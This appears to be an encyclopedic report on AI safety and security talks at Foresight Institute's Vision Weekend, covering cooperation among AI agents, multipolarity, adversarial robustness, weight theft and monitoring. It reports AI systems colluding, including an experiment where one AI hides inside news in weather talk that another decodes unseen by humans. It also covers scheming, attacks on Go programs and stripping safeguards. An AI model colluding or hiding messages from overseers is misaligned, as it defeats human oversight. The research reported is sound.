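# AI safety and security sessions at Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend

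## What Vision Weekend is and what its AI record contains

Vision Weekend is a conference on frontier science and technology that the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, runs two or three times a year. Scientists, company founders, funders and policymakers attend a weekend programme that covers longevity research, neurotechnology, nanotechnology, space and artificial intelligence (AI). Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend* lists six editions between December 2024 and November 2026, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Puerto Rico and London.

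Foresight began in 1986 with a focus on nanotechnology. One co-founder, the engineer Eric Drexler, popularised the idea of building things atom by atom in his writing. The institute hosted the world's first nanotechnology conference, according to its *Vision Weekend USA 2026*. AI is now one of its six focus areas, under the name Secure AI. An older programme, Intelligent Cooperation, deals with cryptography, computer security and AI as ways to help people cooperate. The institute also has ties to people who worry about extreme risks from technology. Esther, who posted an invitation to Vision Weekend on the Effective Altruism Forum, named the philosopher Toby Ord, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among past collaborators.

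Most of what outsiders can see of a Vision Weekend is its short talks. Nine talks from the December 2025 edition on the Foresight Institute's podcast feed last about ten to seventeen minutes each. The event also has office hours, where attendees can visit an organisation, as well as technology demonstrations, one-to-one meetings, a contest for a $10,000 grant and an "unconference" of sessions on topics that attendees propose. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2025* lists AI self-regulation, privacy and d/acc (speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones) among the unconference topics. The recordings on that page are all of presentations, so people who were not there mostly cannot find out what was argued in the participant-led sessions.

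Foresight puts attendance at around 300. Shift + Alt Events, the company that organised the event, also gives 300 guests for the American edition in *Vision Weekend US*, and 200 for a German one in *Foresight's Vision Weekend Europe 2024*. A general ticket to the December 2025 edition cost $600, and a pass that included the private gatherings cost $4,000. Some subsidised places cost $250.

### AI safety and AI security

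AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or goals that conflict with human interests. For example, testers check a model for scheming by looking for signs that it pursues its own goal while hiding this from its developers. Apollo Research, a London company whose founder Marius Hobbhahn spoke at the June 2026 edition, evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

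AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and their hardware against theft, tampering and attack. One example is keeping an intruder from copying a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Such theft is a security problem for the company even if the model behaves well.

A failure of AI security can quickly become a failure of AI safety. A thief who has a model's weights can retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Security specialists often give this kind of reason for their work. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the purpose of the forum, which about 200 people attended, as securing powerful models "to avert catastrophes".

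It also works the other way round, because an AI with bad goals would be an attacker on the computers that run it. That is one reason why *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour debate on Foresight's podcast, covered computer security as well as whether alignment (getting an AI's goals to match human intentions) is possible at all. The debate included seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of its correctness, and Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells.

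Robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs, is part of both AI safety and AI security. If a cleverly worded request gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, safety and security researchers will both want to know why. Judging by their titles, Gleave's *A Science of AI Robustness @ Vision Weekend US 2024* covered this shared topic, while Parikh's *Towards Extreme AI Security @ Vision Weekend US 2024* focused more on security.

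### Editions and track names

The table covers the editions from 2022 to 2026. Its last column lists recordings whose titles concern AI safety, security, cooperation or the general direction of AI, but not talks on AI as a tool for biology or neuroscience. A recording may still exist where the entry is "None found".

| Edition | Date | Place | AI track or theme | Relevant published recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
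| Europe 2022 | Nov 18–20 | Château du Feÿ, France | Single sessions, no track name found | None found |
| USA 2022 | Dec 2–4 | San Francisco and Berkeley | Single sessions, no track name found | None found |
| France 2023 | 2023 | France | Intelligent Cooperation (panel) | "Intelligent Cooperation Panel" |
| USA 2023 | From Dec 1 | San Francisco | None found | None found |
| Europe 2024 | 2024 | Bückeburg Palace, Germany | None found | Primavera de Filippi, "The AI Collaboration Monster" |
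| USA 2024 | Dec 6–8 | Bay Area | Cryptography, Security & AI | Gleave on robustness; Parikh on security; Bear Haon on interpretability |
| Puerto Rico 2025 | Feb 21–23 | Old San Juan | None found | Beatrice Erkers, "Existential Hope Worldbuilding for AI and Beyond" |
| USA 2025 | Dec 5–7 | San Francisco | Cryptography, security and AI | Jesse Posner, "Fiduciary AI"; Anders Sandberg, "AI & Leviathan" |
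| Puerto Rico 2026 | Feb 6–8 | Old San Juan | Cypherpunk | Brandon Goldman, "For-profit Investing for AI Alignment"; Allison Duettmann, "AI Nodes" |
| UK 2026 | June 5–7 | London | Emerging AI Paradigms | Marius Hobbhahn, "The Case for AGI Safety Products"; Greg Wayne on AI assistants; Irina Rish on continual learning |
| USA 2026 | Nov 13–15 | San Francisco | Secure & Sovereign AI | None found |

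None of these track names contains the word "safety". In 2022 the Foresight Institute published one list of sessions for both editions, with titles such as "Secure, Compose, Cooperate!" and "The Intelligent Cooperation Tech Tree" (a tech tree is a map of technologies and their prerequisites). In France in 2023, the AI-related panel took its name from the Intelligent Cooperation programme, and there were also panels on space, neurotechnology, molecular machines and longevity.

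By December 2024 cooperation had dropped out of the name. The Foresight Institute announced a strand called "Cryptography, Security & AI", and another version of the programme had "AGI" in place of "AI", for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The December 2025 edition kept nearly the same words in Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025*. Two months later in Puerto Rico the nearest track was "Cypherpunk", after the movement that defends privacy by means of cryptography, with the backing of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. London had "Emerging AI Paradigms", supported by Apollo Research, and San Francisco in November 2026 had "Secure & Sovereign AI". By sovereign AI Foresight means AI whose data, model and hardware are under its user's control. (Elsewhere the phrase usually refers to nations.)

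The sequence of names may partly reflect a change of mind, from cooperation through security to individual control, but it is weak evidence for one. The 2022 list already had sessions on cryptography and on spyware used by governments, so security was a topic before 2024. Names also varied within a single edition. An early timetable for December 2025 called the AI session "AI for Better AI". Backers may have had some influence too, since Foresight's most expensive sponsorship package includes helping to create a track. The label "Secure & Sovereign AI" was in use before the November programme, as Foresight Institute's *Workshops* lists a separate workshop of that name in Berlin on July 18–19, 2026.

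### How much of the programme concerns AI

AI safety and security make up a small part of the programme. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend 2024* lists 29 talks by track for the December 2024 edition, with three under "Cryptography, Security, AGI", compared with six on neurotechnology and five on longevity. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic was listed to speak on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute was listed to speak on human autonomy, and Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing on using specifications and simulations to oversee narrow AI systems.

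That list was announced in advance, and it leaves out the talks by Gleave and Parikh, both of which were recorded. So a tenth is probably a somewhat low estimate of what people heard.

A year later the share was about the same. The timetable in an earlier version of Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025* lists 33 speakers, excluding the welcome and the office hours, and four of them are in the AI session. The theme of the whole first day was "AI for X", where X stood for biology, neuroscience, space and so on, which makes the small share easy to miss. A talk on using AI to map the wiring of brains fits that theme but has little to do with AI safety. Within the AI session, only one of the four titles, Andrew Trask's "Privacy-preserving AI", is plainly about security. The others were "A New Paradigm for AI", "Universal AI Assistants" and an open conversation with the writer Gwern Branwen.

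London was similar. Of its three AI talks in the table, only Hobbhahn's is about safety. Wayne, who works at Google DeepMind, spoke about what an assistant needs to remember and act in the physical world, and Rish, of the Université de Montréal, argued that making models bigger will not by itself produce systems that keep learning. Both talks are about building more capable AI. They may matter a good deal for safety, but not all of the "Emerging AI Paradigms" session should count as safety.

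### What Foresight has published

The written record of these talks is thin and uneven. Foresight's pages for Parikh's and Gleave's talks contain only the title, the speaker's name and an empty space for the date. Most entries in Foresight Institute's general index, *Recordings*, are similar.

The podcast feed adds little about the December 2025 talks, because all nine episodes have the same stock paragraph about the conference. For example, the title of Jesse Posner's "Fiduciary AI: The New Architecture of Freedom" suggests an AI that owes loyalty to its user, since a fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interest. It is unclear from the description whether Posner meant a legal duty, a technical design or both.

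The Foresight Institute documented its London event better. Each podcast entry has a paragraph on the speaker and another on the argument, which is enough to report the speaker's main claim but rarely the reasons for it. Hobbhahn's entry also shows that an announcement can be misleading about a talk's subject. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom* billed Hobbhahn "on AI scheming", but the published talk is "The Case for AGI Safety Products", and its summary is about whether companies can sell safety tools at a profit. The talk may well have covered scheming too.

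No recording can be found for some of the listed presenters. The December 2025 list includes Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which develops ways to learn from sensitive data without exposing it. Neither appears in the seven talks on the event page or the nine on the podcast feed. For London, Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom 2026* lists Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, and Kathleen Fisher of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Neither appears in the talks on the event page or the six London talks on the podcast feed.

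These four people may have spoken, and may even have been recorded, since Foresight's lists are incomplete. Seven of the nine podcast episodes from December 2025 are missing from that edition's event page. But there is no basis for attributing any particular argument to them at Vision Weekend. Trask gave a 51-minute Foresight seminar in April 2026 on moving privacy tools from research into use. The seminar is good evidence of Trask's views that spring, but not of what Trask may have said in San Francisco four months earlier.

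The most recent edition was scheduled for November 13–15, 2026, in San Francisco, according to Foresight Institute's *Engage*. It very probably went ahead, since those dates have passed and Foresight had sold every ticket. But in late November its page still had no recordings and lacked the "Past Event" label that Foresight puts on finished editions, and no attendee's account has turned up. A gap of a few weeks is normal. Parikh's December 2024 talk went online in March 2025, according to Foresight Institute's *Caleb Parikh*, and the highlight reel from Puerto Rico, in Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend 2026* (2026), appeared about seven weeks after the event.

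Until recordings appear, the November programme shows only what was planned. It advertises more than 50 experts across seven themes but doesn't give talk titles or assign speakers to themes. Some affiliations suggest who might have spoken on AI: Séb Krier is from Google DeepMind, Nicole Ozer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Rosie Campbell from Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. The speaker list also changed before the event. Between an earlier and a later version of Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026*, the podcast host Liv Boeree was removed and the computer scientist Mark Miller was added.

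## Cooperation among many people and AI systems

Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation programme is about how people, institutions and eventually AI systems can work together when they want different things and have little reason to trust one another. The programme's fullest answer is *Gaming the Future*, a 2022 book by computer scientist Mark Miller, Foresight co-founder Christine Peterson and Foresight chief executive Allison Duettmann. Foresight's web page for the book carries an endorsement from Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar who later spoke at two Vision Weekends.

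*Gaming the Future*, in its updated online edition (Duettmann, 2024), starts from voluntary cooperation, meaning dealings that each side is free to refuse. People mostly agree only to what they expect to help them, so a voluntary deal tends to leave someone better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The book offers this principle as a rule of thumb. A deal between two parties can still harm a third, for example when a factory sells to willing customers but its smoke reaches the neighbours.

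Miller, Peterson and Duettmann also claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence and already serves human interests fairly well. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025) uses an old example to show how markets combine scattered knowledge. Thousands of strangers together make pencils, although no single person knows how to make one. On this view, nobody needs to design one supremely capable AI with exactly the right goals. It would be safer to add many AIs to the existing system of property, contracts and institutions, where each needs the consent of others to achieve its goals.

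For this to work, AIs need a way to make binding promises. The book's main candidate is the smart contract, a program that holds what both sides have deposited and releases it once the agreed conditions are met.

They also need computers on which nobody can take what others refuse to give. The central idea is to limit each program's permissions. *Uphold Voluntarism*, the chapter on digital defence, compares a program to a courier, to whom a sensible customer hands a parcel rather than the house keys. On most computers, a program that sorts a list runs with all its user's permissions and could delete every file the user owns, which is like giving the courier the keys. In an "object-capability" system, such as the seL4 kernel, a program gets access only to the items its task requires, although a back door built into the chip at the factory would still defeat this protection.

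### Two AI agents make a trade

Suppose Alice has a digital voucher for 100 hours of computing time. It is worth $400 to her, and Bob would pay up to $1,500 for it. If he buys it for $1,000, Alice gains $600 and Bob gains $500. But they have never met, and they live in different countries. If Alice sends the voucher first, Bob can keep it without paying, and she loses $400. Bob takes a similar risk if he pays first. So each has a reason to wait, and the trade may never happen.

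With AI agents and a smart contract it could go like this:

1. Bob gives his agent control of $1,000 and of nothing else in his account. Alice gives hers the voucher.
2. The agents agree on a price and a Friday deadline, and each checks the contract's code.
3. Each agent deposits its side of the bargain in the contract.
4. Once the contract holds both deposits, it swaps them. If only one has arrived by Friday, the contract returns it.

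Neither owner has to trust the other, and if someone tricks Bob's agent he loses $1,000 at most.

The contract can check that the voucher arrived, but not that the computers are as fast as Alice promised. The book describes a "split contract" for such cases, in which software handles the routine part and an arbitrator both sides chose beforehand settles disputes about the rest. The contract might, for example, hold back $200 of Bob's payment for a week. The code can also be wrong. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, to drain about $50 million, and most of the network's users then agreed to rewrite its records to undo the theft.

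*Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI in Foresight Institute's book, gives an example that leaves out the deposit. Alice's agent has orders to hand over her share of a project as soon as Bob's arrives, and Bob's agent has orders to release his within an hour of receiving hers. Each side can read the other's code. Taken literally, these orders cause a deadlock, because each agent is waiting for the other's share.

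The agents can still cooperate if they can act on proofs about each other. Suppose each agent cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, shows that two such programs do cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove that "a proof of P would make P true", it can prove P. Let P be "both agents cooperate". A proof of P would lead both agents to cooperate, which would make P true. The agents can prove this from each other's code, so by the theorem they can prove P, and they cooperate.

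It's less clear that real negotiators would want this. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), objected that source code is the last thing to show someone you're negotiating with. Another difficulty is that modern AI systems consist of billions of numbers about which people can so far prove very little. The contract with deposits avoids both problems because only the contract itself has to be readable.

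### From Intelligent Cooperation to Secure AI

AI was a side topic in the programme in 2021 but one of its main topics by 2023. *Intelligent Cooperation* (King, 2021) summarises about thirty seminars, on subjects from prediction markets to cooperation with extraterrestrials, and only three have AI in their titles. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) describes a July meeting of sixty people at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, where Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, presented the company's plan for aligning superintelligence. One of the projects participants voted for was about stopping AI systems from colluding against people.

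Foresight Institute's web page for the 2023 workshop, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation* (2023), is now labelled "Secure AI". The successor workshop, in Berlin in 2026, was expected to draw about 80 people. It had three areas, according to Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*: AI that finds and repairs security flaws, AI that protects private data, and decentralised, cooperative AI.

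Foresight Institute describes its current Secure AI area as a way to "improve cooperation across humans and ultimately AIs", which is almost word for word the aim that King gives for the 2021 group. This similarity makes the change of name seem less like a change of aim. However, cooperation was the focus of the whole programme and is now the focus of one of three areas.

The technology map also changed its name, from the Intelligent Cooperation Tech Tree to the Secure AI Tech Tree. The cryptographer Ying Tong Lai presented an early version in France in 2022. The recording, *The Intelligent Cooperation Tech Tree @ Vision Weekend France 2022*, has no summary. Lai had worked on Halo 2, software for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An AI company could in principle use such a proof to show that its model passed a safety test while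 keeping the model secret. The current map shows technical routes to secure and beneficial AI and the bottlenecks on them, so that researchers and funders can see where work is missing.

### What the speakers add to the book

Foresight gives little more than titles for three later talks on cooperation, so the speakers' own publications are the best guide to their ideas.

Kristian Rönn's *The Path to Intelligent Cooperation @ Vision Weekend Europe 2024* came out in the same year as Rönn's book *The Darwinian Trap*. In the book, Rönn argues that competition often selects for behaviour that helps one competitor and harms everyone. An AI company that skips safety tests can take customers from a careful rival, which then has to copy it or shrink. This example is a difficulty for *Gaming the Future* because every sale in it is voluntary. Rönn proposes a remedy based on reputation, in which people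 would forecast how much harm a company will do, and partners and investors would act on the forecasts.

De Filippi spoke at the same event on "The AI Collaboration Monster". In *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020), De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers argue that blockchains don't remove the need for trust. Users still depend on the people who write the code and run the network, and those people need some form of government. The DAO is a good illustration. (Nothing in the paper explains the monster.)

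Rachel Freedman, an AI researcher, discussed what an AI should do when it serves several people who disagree. Foresight Institute lists her talk, given at the 2024 American edition, as "Aligning AI to Multiple Principals". *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends voting theory as a guide.

In a standard example from that theory, one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ranking satisfies every majority, but a developer who trains a model on these people's ratings has to settle on one. Miller and the co-authors would rather give everyone their own AI. That helps, but the problem returns when a family, a company or a city needs to share one.

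### Open and closed models

The six people on the 2023 panel in France included De Filippi, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. They debated whether developers should release powerful models openly. According to Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend France*, one side pointed to the danger of giving many people access to such technology, and the other to public collaboration and the chance to counter malicious AI models. The notes don't record who took which side. They also mention "decentralized and sovereign AI systems", three years before "Secure & Sovereign AI" became a track.

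The same dispute was going on elsewhere that year. In *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues weighed the risk of an unprecedented concentration of power against the risk of misuse. A November 2023 news report reprinted by OpenUK (2023) listed OpenAI and Anthropic on the closed side and Meta, Stability AI and EleutherAI on the open side, and noted suspicion of commercial motives. In the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit 2023* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Ng described a year of unexpected effort to talk governments out of laws that would make open-source software impractical.

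Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, appeal to people who want power over AI to stay dispersed, because no company can take them back. But companies also can't recall copies whose safeguards users have removed.

Much depends on whether defence is easier than attack, which differs by field. Thousands of well-meaning programmers can use an open model to find software flaws, and each repair protects everyone who installs it. They could do much less against a pathogen designed with the same model, since vaccines take far longer to develop than software patches. Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to, because a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a free model than a person with one chip.

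### The case for a multipolar future

Most of this work assumes that a multipolar future, in which many AI systems and institutions hold power and none dominates, is better than a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control of the world. The case for it rests on three premises:

- Concentrated power is dangerous, whoever holds it.
- No AI system will quickly outrun all the others.
- Rival systems can keep one another in check under secure rules.

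Plenty of historical evidence supports the claim about concentrated power. Foresight Institute also argues that if a government believes a rival will soon control the world through AI, it has a reason to strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons, even if the belief is false.

Miller and the co-authors write that the world must prevent a takeover by a single power at all costs. In *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a detailed response to the book, the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that life under a dictator, even an AI with Vladimir Putin's goals, would be better than extinction. That seems right, even though a takeover is a real danger. If spreading powerful AI widely lowers the chance of tyranny but raises the chance that everyone dies, then preventing a takeover at all costs is bad advice.

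This was a large part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Miller. Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international treaty that bans everyone from building superintelligence. Miller thinks such a pause would make a singleton more likely. For example, law-abiding developers could stop, leaving a secret project with no competition.

The debate seems to have been separate from any Vision Weekend. Nothing in its description indicates that it was recorded at one, and the copy Lifeboat Foundation posted in *ASI Risks* on September 5, 2025 advertises that December's Vision Weekend as upcoming.

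### Will one system outrun the rest?

A balance of power needs powers of roughly similar strength. It fails if one AI improves so fast that the others have no time to respond, which researchers call a hard takeoff. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written before their book, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann conceded the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that a hard takeoff is more likely than a slow one. They replied that anyone able to give the first such AI a safe goal could instead have many copies of it serve many different owners. This helps only if the developers control what they have built. Copies that share a hidden flaw may all end up on the same side.

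Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, has doubted that a hard takeoff will happen. Naam's *Contrarian Views on the State of AI @ Vision Weekend Puerto Rico* has no published summary, but the argument is in a 2014 essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. Suppose the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the work, so it can design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind is only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so AIs stop producing smarter successors.

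The example assumes that every design starts from nothing, but real developers build on the previous model. With that correction, the same square law gives steady progress and still no explosion. If the work grows more slowly than the square, progress speeds up, but nobody knows which law is true.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is much faster than Naam's essay would suggest. It also makes small leads matter more, because at this pace a developer six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about three times as long.

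Some bottlenecks that would slow a takeoff remain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. So AI is speeding up AI research but isn't yet running it alone. Several companies remain close enough to compete, and the premise has held so far, though it looks weaker than it did when the book came out.

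### Can rivals check one another?

Miller and the co-authors take the United States Constitution as their model. Its designers divided power so that ambitious people would check one another, rather than relying on officials to be virtuous. A society of AIs might work similarly.

Bayesian Investor points out that this depends on politicians being fairly bad at colluding. AIs may be much better at it, since they could exchange ideas in richer forms than words or read each other's code. Yudkowsky expects that they would agree to pursue a shared set of goals, so humans would in effect face a single power. The debate's index lists about half an hour of discussion on such coalitions and on whether people would have the leverage to join one.

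The blogger's best analogy is about cats, which are good at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet. But people also cooperate to have cats neutered, and cats can't join that conversation.

Some collusion is already technically possible. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it that it could discuss the weather but not the news. When asked about the shares, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint, but human observers did not. In the trade between Alice and Bob, two agents with this ability could agree on terms that suited neither owner, and the contract would carry out those terms exactly.

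Hammond, who was on the 2023 panel, has since led a systematic study of these problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents want the same thing but still get in each other's way, from conflict and collusion. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, open source code reduces conflict by making promises more believable, but it also makes secret alliances easier to keep. The anti-collusion group that Duettmann and colleagues describe ran into the same difficulty, since tools that block collusion may also block useful cooperation or be used for surveillance.

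An AI can't be sure that the code it has read is the code its partner is running, and Bayesian Investor thinks full mergers of goals will take a good while for this and other reasons. Eric Drexler proposes using varied systems as critics of one another, giving each only the information it needs and wiping its memory between tasks. Bayesian Investor gives a 50% chance that this would allow enough time to find something more stable. Checks among rivals therefore look possible, but only if somebody deliberately builds and pays for them, and companies may not do so unless they are already worried about collusion.

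### Where people fit in

Even a stable balance among AIs might leave people with little influence. The book's main answer is comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything still gains by specialising and trading. The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their numbers fell. Peterson and colleagues had been more pessimistic than the book, and suggested giving everyone tradable rights to unclaimed resources in space in case human labour lost its value.

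Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use this to object to the whole picture of civilisation as a friendly superintelligence. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens, and so does the pressure to keep people content. People can lose influence this way without any AI seizing power or breaking a contract, and losing it in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in others.

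Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, makes a similar point in *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a Foresight recording. The recording is related to Sandberg's December 2025 Vision Weekend talk, "AI & Leviathan", which has no published summary. In the recording, Sandberg treats laws and markets as tools that extend human thinking and depend on people acting for themselves. AI could greatly improve coordination but also make human autonomy unnecessary for producing wealth. Sandberg asks whether people can have the better coordination and still keep a place worth living in.

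In response, the book proposes strengthening the human side with AI assistants that bargain for their owners, and perhaps with technology that improves human abilities. People who own shares in an automated economy could also live well without working in it. But their ownership would depend on law, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to protect their property.

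## Securing AI systems and giving users control of them

Vision Weekend's AI sessions tend to group four aims together. One is to stop outsiders from stealing a model. The others are to keep it well behaved when people try to trick it, to watch what it does, and to put it under its user's control. They protect different people from different threats:

| Aim | Who gains protection | From whom | Talk |
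|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft | The developer, and the public if thieves would misuse the model | Spies, criminals and disloyal staff | Caleb Parikh, 2024 |
| Robustness | Anyone who relies on the model's behaviour | People who feed it hostile inputs | Adam Gleave, 2024 |
| Oversight | The organisation that runs the AI, and people its actions affect | The AI itself, and people who misuse it | Marius Hobbhahn, 2026 |
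| User control | The user | AI companies, governments and hackers | Jesse Posner, 2025; ML Sudo, 2026 |

A chatbot company wants to protect its users from hostile web pages and to stop a few users from misusing the model. Users may also need protection from the company itself. Progress on one of these aims can set back another.

### Keeping a model from being copied

Parikh's "Towards Extreme AI Security" has no published summary, but Parikh's other engagements suggest that "extreme" meant secure against governments' hackers. Foresight Institute's *d/acc*, an invitation to a salon on AI security, lists Parikh as a speaker alongside Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who have both worked on protecting advanced models from such hackers. Lahav and Nevo, in *The AI Security Landscape*, stress how much money and skill these attackers have. A RAND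 report that Nevo co-wrote, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

A model's weights are hard to guard because they are so compact. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. But a terabyte is still huge compared with the text that a model sends its users, so defenders can slow a theft by limiting how much data a server sends out. At 10 gigabytes a day, the server can still send more than a billion words of replies, but sending out a copy of the weights would take 100 days. This limit does little against a trusted employee inside the building, so companies also have to restrict who can access the weights.

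The work began late. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalled that Anthropic's whole security team in 2022 was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. The size of that team is a poor guide to the company's defences in late 2026, but it helps explain why people in the field use words like "extreme".

Even perfect protection against theft would not restrict what a model's owner does with the model. It could also strengthen a company that already has too much power, which is the worry behind the case for a multipolar future.

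### Gleave's question about robustness

Gleave's recorded Foresight talk has no published summary either, but Gleave gave another talk on the same subject about six weeks earlier. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) asked whether the first models capable of severe harm would still be vulnerable to simple tricks. Making models bigger has fixed many weaknesses that no one worked on directly, and poor robustness may or may not be another.

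Researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. It exploited the way KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring, a danger that amateurs easily learn to see. Go should be an easy setting in which to secure an AI system, because the rules allow few moves and the best programs are far better than any human.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was training on examples of the ring attack, which KataGo's developer had already done, and KataGo had stopped losing to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%. Next they had an attacker and a defender take turns training for nine rounds. The last attacker won 90% of its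 games after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defender, and it still won 42% when the defender searched far more deeply before each move. Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, and the ring attack worked on that too.

So the programs had learned to resist particular attacks without learning the general lesson, even where it was a single idea that a beginner can grasp.

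For language models, the results are more mixed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with between about 8 million and 14 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly on simple tasks such as spotting spam. Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model more than fifty times the size of another was easier to fool.

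Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks that worked, helped much more. The computing power an attacker needs for a given success rate, A, roughly follows A ∝ Dˢ, where D is the computing power used for this training and s is below 1. Attackers therefore gain when both sides increase their computing power by the same factor. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much would only double the amount an attacker needs.

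In the October talk, Gleave had described attack and defence as more evenly matched, with doubling the defence doubling the resources needed to attack, and had said that the balance hardly changed with model size. The final version of the paper, from 2025, reports a worse result for defenders on the first point and a better one on the second. The attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow, and if that continued, very large models could take more resources to attack than to defend. But that would mean extrapolating a long way, from spam filters to systems many times larger that do much more varied work.

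Developers may also be better off than the law suggests, because they do the training once, while an attacker in these experiments has to spend computing power again on every input. Gleave also noted that the leading companies have far more computing power than a nonprofit, and suggested that they try adversarial training at a larger scale.

### Would anyone pay for oversight?

If nobody can make a model reliably robust, somebody has to monitor it. Hobbhahn's talk was about who might fund the tools for this. According to Foresight Institute, he said that safety and profit are not inherently in tension and that the field needs more founders. He makes the full argument in a January 2026 essay, *The case for AGI safety products*. He notes that firms spend about 5–10% as much on IT security as on IT, and thinks AI safety could become a market of similar proportions. His best candidate is monitoring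 AI agents, since most companies that use agents will want to know when one goes wrong.

The difficulty is that the worst harms from AI would fall mainly on people who aren't customers. Suppose a company's coding agents have a 2% chance each year of wrecking a database worth $10 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so a monitor that prevents it for $100,000 is worth buying. Now suppose the agents also expose strangers to an expected $5 million of harm a year, and the company would pay only $50,000 of that in damages. It wouldn't spend $100,000 to prevent that harm, although society as a whole would be far better off if it did.

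Hobbhahn answers that the same product can often do both jobs. A monitoring system that catches one kind of failure well is easy to adapt to others, and access controls that stop a dishonest employee will also restrain a misbehaving AI. In the example, the company buys the monitor to protect its database, and the strangers get some protection without paying for it.

This seems right as far as it goes, but commercial and safety incentives can diverge when a company chooses what to improve next. A monitoring company could spend its next million dollars on reducing false alarms, which customers notice every day, or on catching an AI that hides its goals, which most customers will never see. The market clearly favours reducing false alarms. Hobbhahn accepts that where the incentives don't match, safety products are "an actively bad idea" because they draw people away from more important work.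 BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups*, an otherwise enthusiastic case for such companies, also concedes that some critical work is hard to support commercially.

Liability could narrow the gap by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause, and insurers might then insist on monitoring. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. For catastrophic risks, some combination of regulation and charity still looks necessary.

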